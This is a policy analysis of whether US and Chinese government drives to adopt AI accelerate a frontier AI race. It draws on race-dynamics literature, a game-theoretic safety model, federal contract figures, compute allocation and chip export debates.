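Critics of the AI race fear that a government that promotes AI to beat a rival will also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. An adoption drive of this kind brings the language of the race to ministries and firms that had no part in it. It can also alarm the rival and give developers an argument against safety rules. But most of these critics write about frontier development and say little about the use of AI in hospitals or factories, so their case against adoption drives is missing some steps.

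### How talk of a race could start one

Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They noted that people increasingly described AI as a race for strategic advantage. They accepted that this partly reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and states such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI.

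Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The narrative can do harm even before a race begins. If American officials believe that China is rushing to build superintelligence, they may rush too, which would give Chinese officials a reason to do what the Americans feared. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for ways of presenting AI that would encourage collaboration, which a government could adopt without canceling any of its AI purchases.

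Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) concluded that the story of a China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). That conclusion is about frontier AI, and China could still compete hard over AI in factories without planning to reach superintelligence first.

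In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors describe technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on that paper, write that much of the lobbying for the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They compare the industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats.

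The companies also used the race narrative while the government was preparing its Action Plan. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the officials collecting comments on the plan of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). A frontier developer benefits from both parts of a plan that loosens rules and tells agencies to buy frontier models. But OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't show whether its warning about China's intentions was true.

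How much the language matters depends on how each country would respond to the other. The usual argument for racing is that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The language would then matter little, because both would race anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject that picture. They think people overestimate the benefits of racing, and they argue that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. If they are right, each country's choice depends on what it expects from the other, and a government that promises "global dominance" from its AI program could change those expectations even if the program mostly pays for hospital software.

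### Trading safety rules for speed

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. For example, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the US warned that America would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

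Abiri doesn't dispute that AI raises real security problems. But he argues that dropping the rules would make a country safer only if the lead it gained lasted, the rules had been slowing innovation considerably, and the extra speed protected the country more than the lost safeguards had.

On the first condition, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Test scores don't capture everything, but a country that permanently gave up a safety rule might gain a lead that disappeared within a year or two.

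Abiri's evidence on the second condition is weaker. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence that rules do little harm than that they help.

For the third condition, he looks at cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and AI that people can't control in the long term. He thinks deregulation makes all of these worse for every country. If each government drops its rules because it fears the other, both end up more vulnerable, which explains his title.

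Abiri's argument applies to adoption drives that remove rules. He wants to keep disclosure requirements, liability and checks on where digital content comes from, which affect how AI is used as well as how it is developed. His argument doesn't apply to a subsidy for hospital software or to a purchase that comes with strict tests. The Regulation Sacrifice is about reaching frontier capabilities first rather than getting AI into clinics sooner.

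### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would endanger the United States because it could lose the race and because the race could lead to war. A race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might let AI decide on nuclear launches. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

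They doubt that China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over its data centers while superintelligence is still theoretical. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

Rendall and colleagues come closest to discussing adoption in their argument about the danger of war. There they claim that a race speeds up military adoption, not that military adoption starts a race. Adoption could also speed up a race if the Pentagon responded to a Chinese lead in military adoption by asking American developers for more capable models, but the paper doesn't describe this case.

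The third danger is that people lose control of AI. Developers in a race have less time for alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend, and may divert staff and money from it. Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks, who had warned against a "Manhattan Project" for AI, feared that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that the US government would have to care enough about safety to use the lead that way. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Their judgment is somewhat harsh, since the Action Plan recommends research into how AI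 systems work and Trump set up reviews of frontier models in June 2026. But the reviews are voluntary, and neither measure requires a developer to give up any of its lead.

Rendall and colleagues would rather have countries share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government could share alignment methods even without a treaty.

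They don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, although they fear it might start if the American narrative takes hold. Their view of China weakens the case against adoption drives, because China has had a large one with numerical targets since August 2025. If it still isn't racing at the frontier, a country can evidently push adoption hard without joining the race. This fits better with a narrower claim, that the danger comes from presenting adoption as a fight for dominance.

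### A critic of the race who wants more adoption

Alvin Wang Graylin, the technology executive who rejects the idea that China would keep going if America slowed down, criticizes the race to AGI but recommends competing over adoption. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that AI has no finish line and that a lead in it doesn't last. He says the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. As good models become cheap, he expects the advantage to go to whoever uses them best.

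Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and schools. He wants both countries to concentrate on hares first. They could pursue superintelligence together later, once they understood how to manage its risks.

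If Graylin is right, an American adoption drive could draw money and attention away from the frontier race. However, he also shows how a contest over adoption can create pressure to shorten testing, even if nobody is trying to build AGI. He complains that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work, while Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, and he calls this a "structural disadvantage".

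### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

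The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if it wins with a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

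Suppose country A has a capability of 0.8, country B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If A were more careful, B would gain by cutting its own safety to win. At a safety level of 0.4, A's score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. To beat that, B would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. B also expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets A win, so it has nothing to gain by cutting its precautions. But if A raised its safety to 0.5, B could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. B would then take the risk, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 from losing.

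Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, teams gain more by skipping precautions than by being skilled. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each country knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
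| Two countries, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five countries, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody can measure enmity or µ in the real world, so the table is useful for comparisons but not as a forecast. More enmity always increases the risk. Adding teams usually increases it too, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high.

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about how capable their rivals are, or even how capable they are themselves. A country that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

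### Adoption drives in the model

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss adoption, so applying their model to adoption drives extends their work. In the model, a drive could make victory more valuable, increase enmity or give each country more information about its rival.

The model fixes the value of winning at 1, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how to include changes in the size of the prize. They study a proposal that developers promise to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. If the promise reduces what the winner and the losers receive by the same proportion, nobody behaves differently. But if it narrows the gap between winning and losing, it works like a reduction in enmity, and the winner takes more precautions.

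Suppose each country values its own success at 100 points, its rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so it is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, as in the earlier example. An adoption drive could then change the outcome in several ways:

- If the drive prepares factories and hospitals to profit from a national victory, winning might be worth 150 points while losing is still worth 50. Enmity rises to 0.67, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent.
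- If the drive increases both values by half, to 150 and 75, enmity and the risk stay the same.
- If it helps hospitals use the best model from any country, losing might be worth 80 points and winning still 100. Enmity falls to 0.2, and A can afford complete safety.

The effect of a larger prize therefore depends on who can share it. A hospital that has trained its staff to use AI can benefit from a foreign breakthrough too, unless its government bars it from buying foreign models.

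The language of dominance would raise enmity more directly. If leaders came to see a rival's success as a national catastrophe and enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, A would cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would be 75 percent, even if the government bought the same software.

Information about capabilities could also add to the danger. With two countries and enmity of 0.5, the risk in the table rises from 0 to 42 percent when the countries go from knowing nothing to knowing everyone's capabilities. But the model is about the capability to build AI, so it applies better to the Action Plan's request for intelligence on foreign frontier projects than to the plan's assessments of rivals' adoption.

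Adoption might also raise capability by funding better models. In the example with A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, suppose an American-style drive raised A's capability to 0.9. Its lead would grow to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent. If the drive instead raised B's capability to 0.7, the lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance would rise to 80 percent. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead is safer, as long as the rival doesn't respond by catching up.

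The model also leaves out a likely way for adoption to speed up a race. In the model, a country can finish sooner only by skipping precautions, but a real developer with more customers might buy more chips and keep all its precautions.

### If there is no single winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI will transform the world, so the race has only one winner. Diffusion theorists disagree because they expect a general-purpose technology to spread to many countries and produce its benefits slowly. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) similarly compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and predicted many AI arms races instead of a single one between the United States and China.

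Experts disagree about whether superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups their views by doctrine. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all the others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how powerful it would be but expect it to escape human control. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" think AI will take over much human work without giving any country a decisive advantage.

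The model can represent part of the diffusion theorists' objection. If the loser soon gets most of the winner's benefits, enmity is low and there is little reason to skip precautions in order to win. The critics can reply that countries act on what their leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this may accept serious risks to come first, even if the technology would have spread anyway.

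In the model, a small lead is the most dangerous kind, because the leader can't be careful without being overtaken. Abiri and Graylin cite the narrowing gap as evidence that a lead isn't worth much, but it also gives leaders more reason to cut corners if they still believe in a single prize.

This reply supports the critics' fear of a frontier race better than their case against adoption drives. A president who expects one country to win everything would press developers to hurry even without an adoption drive. A drive speeds up the race only if it strengthens that belief, widens the gap between winning and losing, or gives developers resources they would otherwise lack.

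The critics can also answer that there might be a single winner. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that at some point the leading country could keep its advantage indefinitely, even though he denies that China is now racing for such an advantage.

If a race does exist, fear of disaster may not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players who fear coming second race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, fear of disaster does increase safety. If A and B valued a disaster at −100 points instead of 0, with winning still worth 100 and losing 50, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and A would double its safety to 0.8. Convincing leaders that AI could be catastrophic would therefore help under the second model but not under the first.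 If the first model is right, governments would have to reduce the advantage of finishing first, for example by agreeing in advance to share the benefits.

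## Whether adoption drives bring more money and compute to frontier training

An adoption drive helps pay for frontier training only if it brings in users who would not have come otherwise. Those users must also pay a frontier developer more than it costs to serve them, and the developer must spend the surplus on research and training.

### How much adoption the programs add

The share of American firms using AI is rising, though not very fast. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms use it more, so these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. By July 2026, the share of firms was 22 percent on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

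No comparable figure exists from before the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A hospital that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the apparent growth between the two series therefore comes from the change in wording.

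Firms' forecasts offer a rough substitute for a before-and-after comparison. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. If the government had persuaded many firms that had no plans to use AI, actual use should have exceeded the forecast by more. This evidence is weak because the government's plan was already public when the firms answered. Firms' forecasts had also been too high in 2023, so adoption might have fallen short of the forecast again without the drive.

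McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that companies were using AI in more of their work but that the share reporting any effect on profit had barely changed in a year. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Because of that spread, the survey can't be used to separate the effect of American policy from that year's other events, and neither can the Census series.

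To isolate the effect of policy, researchers would need similar organizations that a program treated differently. They could compare hospitals just inside a regulatory sandbox with those just outside it, or Chinese factories that narrowly won a compute voucher with those that narrowly missed one.

The evidence is better when the government is the user. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026, five months after launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Some of these people would have started using a chatbot on their own, but it is very unlikely that a million would have done so on a military network.

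### What the Pentagon has paid

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that the total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon took up every option.

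The sums in the public record so far are much smaller. The Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, 1 percent of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a private copy of the federal contract record. By the end of March 2026, an amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its listed potential value by one dollar. Anthropic (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*) and Google (another HigherGov record) each received the same initial obligation.

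The true total is probably higher. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, including a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies without saying what it would pay them (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

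Total federal spending on AI is larger, but most of it doesn't seem to go to frontier developers. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, count $7.2 billion in obligations and $91.8 billion in potential contract value. Nearly all of that potential value is at the Defense Department, and companies such as Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC hold most of the contract value. A contractor that builds a logistics system may pay OpenAI or Google for access to a model, but it also has to pay its own engineers.

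### What civilian agencies have paid

Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing. In August and September 2025, GSA, the government's purchasing agency, arranged for each of them to buy ChatGPT and Claude for $1 apiece, Gemini for $0.47 and Grok for $0.42. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 441 federal agencies. If every agency had accepted all four offers, the developers would have received a total of $1,274.49.

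At such prices, more adoption leaves a developer with less for training, because it has to use chips to answer civil servants' questions and gets no money to buy more chips.

Some agencies now have to pay more. GSA announced that, from October 2026, OpenAI charges them by usage, at half its normal price and with no minimum order. GSA's *Buy SI* lists a 40 percent discount from Anthropic until January 2029, and nominal prices for Gemini and Grok that expire in February and March 2027. GSA also says its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion, but that figure reflects discounts, not money developers received.

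If all 3.5 million federal employees with access to these tools each used $10 worth a month after the discount, the developers would receive a combined $420 million a year. Not all of it would be available for training. If a developer spends 50 cents on inference for each dollar of its list price, a 50 percent discount leaves nothing for training. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) had to raise the estimate of OpenAI's inference costs in *Can AI companies become profitable?* within weeks of publishing it, so outsiders can't estimate the margin with much confidence.

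### Public money next to private money

Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and a report in August had put the figure at just over $40 billion. At either rate, OpenAI's revenue would match the Pentagon's recorded obligation to it in less than half an hour and the full $200 million in one or two days.

The table compares public money with the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Alphabet and Amazon later raised their plans. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* covers the 31 months from September 2023 to March 2026, and the annual federal figure is the yearly average of the $7.2 billion over that period.

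| Money | Amount | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Pentagon obligations to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | $6 million | 0.0008% |
| Ceilings of the four Pentagon awards | $800 million | 0.1% |
| All federal AI obligations, per year | $2.8 billion | 0.4% |
| Reported annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $135 billion | 19% |

The last row adds Axios's figure for OpenAI to the $65 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both are annualized rates, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in a year. The $725 billion pays for much besides frontier training, such as ordinary cloud services. Still, even if all federal money for AI had gone to these two developers, it would have equaled about 2 percent of their revenue.

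A drive could bring in more money by persuading private firms to adopt AI. Suppose American firms provide $60 billion of the developers' revenue, and a drive raises the share of firms using AI from 21 to 22 percent. If the new users spent as much as existing ones, revenue would rise by almost $3 billion, which is more than all federal AI obligations in a year. The new users would probably be smaller and spend less, and some would choose open-weight models, which trailed the best closed models by only four months in 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. Even so, a try-first culture that led one more firm in a hundred to adopt AI could matter more to frontier developers than anything the government has bought from them.

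### Subsidies and investment in China

China's AI+ guidance gave no spending figure, so the best figures come from local governments and companies. In July 2025 Shanghai promised 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in vouchers: 600 million for compute, 300 million for the use of models and 100 million for data. In February 2025 the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba had announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Shanghai's vouchers equal less than 1 percent of that annual average, though they could still matter to a small developer that can't afford to rent a large cluster.

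State investment funds are much larger than Shanghai's vouchers. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, 60 times as much. But the fund buys stakes in companies and expects to get its money back. If it invests in a frontier laboratory, the money speeds up frontier scaling whether or not any factory adopts AI.

Public money may matter more in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies have less private capital. But Chinese developers also have trouble buying advanced chips. A voucher can help one laboratory outbid another for the chips in a Chinese data center, but it can't add chips that export controls keep out of the country.

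### Permits, investors and data

The American plan's measures on permits and electricity could do more for frontier training than its purchases. Another $2 million would make little difference to a developer that has already bought its chips, but faster approval of a power line could let it start training months earlier. These measures are not adoption measures, but officials may use adoption to justify them, for instance by telling a town that its new data center will serve hospitals.

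Government contracts can also attract investors, so a contract may bring a developer more money than it pays directly. Breaking Defense reported that OpenAI and xAI both used their Pentagon awards to launch government business units. OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025. If a government endorsement led investors to pay 1 percent more for the same shares in a sale of that size, the developer would gain $400 million, or 200 times what the Pentagon first obligated. Nobody has measured such an effect, and investors may care far more about sales to companies.

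Federal users could help developers improve their models too, though the contracts seem to limit this. All four Pentagon agreements of 2025 include a two-way "information sharing" clause, according to Biddle. OpenAI promised not to train its models on what civilian agencies type or receive, according to Particle's *GSA Adds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to Federal AI List*.

A developer can learn a lot from a customer without training on the customer's data. Engineers who watch an agent fail to reorder spare parts, for example, know what to work on next. CDAO said one purpose of the awards was to help the companies understand national security needs. What the engineers learn could improve the developer's general models if agents fail in the same way elsewhere, but not if the problem is in the Pentagon's parts catalog.

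### Serving users or training models

Adoption takes chips away from research at first but may pay for more research chips later. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 for research and training and 40,000 for serving users. An adoption drive brings in customers who need another 10,000, which the developer takes from research. After costs, these customers pay enough each year to buy 5,000 new chips, all of which go to research. The table shows how many chips research has each year, compared with 60,000 without the drive.

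| Year | If the developer can buy chips | If it can't buy chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 55,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 65,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 70,000 | 50,000 |

Research returns to its old level in the third year, but doesn't make up for the computing it lost until the end of the fifth. So this drive would slow the developer down during the most dangerous period of the race if that period falls within the next two years. More profitable customers would shorten the delay, and investors could remove it by paying for the chips in advance, as they often do for American developers. Chinese developers are closer to the right-hand column, which fits the complaint by Alibaba's Lin Junyang that serving customers uses up most of their computing power.

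AI developers divide their compute in different ways. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. OpenAI has gained many users since then, so the split may be quite different in 2026.

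Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. A developer with enough money can therefore outbid other users and add compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows. But an adoption drive also gives those other users more reason to bid. A hospital chain that rents chips to run a free model pays OpenAI nothing and makes the chips OpenAI wants slightly scarcer.

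Better software and hardware reduce the conflict, because developers can serve more users with the same computing power. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while computing capacity grew only 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Yet Epoch found in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so all of the extra capacity may go to serving users.

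The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. To train a reasoning model, developers have it attempt many problems and reward the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, even though no customer sees them. Chips bought to serve hospitals during the day could do this kind of training at night.

### Selling American chips to China

The dispute over chip sales to China arises because a chip that spreads American technology there can also train a Chinese frontier model.

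American officials have tried to sell chips that are better for inference than for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under earlier export rules. It has about 15 percent of the raw computing speed of Nvidia's H200 but more than 80 percent of its memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read stored data). Bandwidth matters a lot for inference because a model has to read its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory to write each new token. Training depends more on raw speed. The H20 is therefore much better suited to running a model for a hospital than to training a new one.

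In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is good at both tasks, so this decision helped Chinese training much more. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 limited sales of such a chip in China to half the amount shipped to American customers and required exporters to certify that American supply was sufficient. The rule protects American developers from shortages, but it also lets Chinese sales grow whenever American sales do.

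Restricting how Chinese buyers use the chips wouldn't solve the problem. If Alibaba promised to use its H200s only to serve customers, it could move its other chips from serving customers to training. The more China adopts AI, the more chips Alibaba could free up this way.

Supporters of selling American chips to China, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, argue that a ban helps Huawei. They may be right if Huawei has chips that it can't sell. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Chinese companies will buy the American chips as well as Huawei's, and Huawei will lose nothing. The two sides also differ over timing, since a sale helps Chinese developers train models now, while a ban might help Chinese chipmakers catch up in several years. Someone who expects the frontier race to be decisive soon has more reason to oppose the sales than someone who expects AI to spread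 over decades.

Beijing has its own reason to limit the trade, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no data-center revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. The sales that Americans are arguing about may be small for now.

### Whether private demand would have been enough

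Skeptics can reply that frontier scaling would have gone just as fast without government programs. The amounts of public money and the trend in investment both support this view. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and in 2026 it was in line with Epoch's earlier projection. The American and Chinese adoption drives of 2025 did not push it visibly above the trend. But the trend can't establish what would have happened without the drives. If the government had not made permits easier to get, electricity shortages might have pulled investment below the projection.

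Anthropic's growth after its break with the Trump administration suggests that government customers are not important for frontier scaling. In February 2026 the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, which led to a legal battle. OpenAI kept its Pentagon work, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

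Anthropic's case is good evidence that a leading developer can do without federal contracts. But one company's experience can't settle the matter, particularly as the dispute also brought Anthropic publicity and support from other technology companies. The case also doesn't show whether the government's promotion of AI encouraged private firms to adopt it, since Anthropic could still sell to those firms.

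More evidence will come when the nominal prices for Gemini and Grok expire in early 2027. If agencies keep using these models at close to the market price, the drive will have created paying customers, and contract records should show how much they spend. If they stop, the earlier adoption will have used the developers' computing power and brought them little in return.

To find out whether the money reaches training, researchers also need to know how developers use their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers devote to research, training and inference. If a sharp rise in government-backed adoption led to more inference and, a year or two later, to more research compute than private sales could explain, the skeptics would have to reconsider. A similar test for China would need estimates for Chinese developers,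 which Epoch did not include at launch.

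## Whether governments react to each other's adoption

A hospital's AI subscription helps pay for a developer's chips whether or not anyone abroad notices it. But adoption speeds up a race through rivalry only if a government learns about a rival country's use of AI and changes its own policy in response. American and Chinese officials often mention each other's countries when they talk about AI, but they rarely point to how widely AI is used there.

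### What would count as a reaction

A policy is a reaction to a rival's adoption of AI if officials make it after learning of the rival's use, cite that use as a reason, and would not have made the policy otherwise. Suppose an American health agency learns that Chinese clinics use AI to analyze scans, and then doubles its budget for such software. If the agency had already planned to request the money because it was short of radiologists, the increase was not a reaction to the Chinese clinics, even if officials cited them to strengthen the request.

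The third condition is the hardest to check because the reasons officials give in public may not be their real ones. They may cite a rival to win votes for a policy they already wanted for domestic reasons, or react to secret intelligence about a rival while giving a different explanation.

The effect of a rival's progress also depends on what alarms a government and how it responds. A speech about China's progress in AI may refer to its factories, its sales abroad or its frontier models. In response, the United States could pay for a larger training run, which is the only one of these responses that counts as frontier scaling, buy AI for its own factories or refuse to sell China chips.

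In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest that arms races might begin once leaders base decisions on a rival's relative AI power. They measure that power by computing capacity and the number of frontier models. A government that used the same measure might respond to robots in a rival's factories by building data centers. But their model is a diagram of possible causes and effects, and they have not yet tested it against data.

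### What American officials cite

The American Action Plan attributes slow adoption to domestic problems such as distrust and complicated rules, and doesn't mention adoption by Chinese hospitals or factories. It does mention rivals on other subjects. The text on AGORA says that American energy capacity has stagnated "while China has rapidly built out their grid" and that adversaries have "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data. If Chinese adoption had been a concern, the plan would probably have mentioned that too.

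The armed forces are a partial exception. The plan says the military must "aggressively adopt AI" to keep its global preeminence, and it asks for regular comparisons with rivals' use of AI. Those comparisons could later lead the Pentagon to react to rivals, but the plan cites no Chinese military program that the Pentagon has to match.

The plan also came out a month before China's AI+ guidance, so it can't have been a response to the guidance's 70 percent target. Its drafters could have known about the broader AI+ initiative, which was already more than a year old.

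In 2026, American politicians mostly talked about who had the better technology. At a congressional hearing in June, members of both parties wanted to keep America's lead and make sure the next breakthrough happened there (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In July, analysts told lawmakers to slow China's momentum and speed up American technology (Magnier, 2026, *US must act quickly to counter China's growing tech progress, lawmakers told*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months when he warned against overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). His estimate compares how good the models are and doesn't cover how widely institutions such as hospitals use them.

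Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer, came closer to linking adoption to the rivalry. On September 23, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States, Stanley rejected a slowdown in AI development and praised the growth of GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He spoke of "a big difference" between the Chinese and American approaches, but the article does not quote him on how widely the Chinese army uses AI. The Pentagon also had a domestic reason to promote the platform, because it had lost staff.

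The clearest official response to AI adoption within China comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, though many such robots use little or no AI. In its 2025 report, the commission responded to China's deployment of robots and autonomous systems by recommending trade remedies, work on standards and export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. None of these measures would directly add robots to American factories, and a tariff on cheap Chinese robots could slow adoption there.

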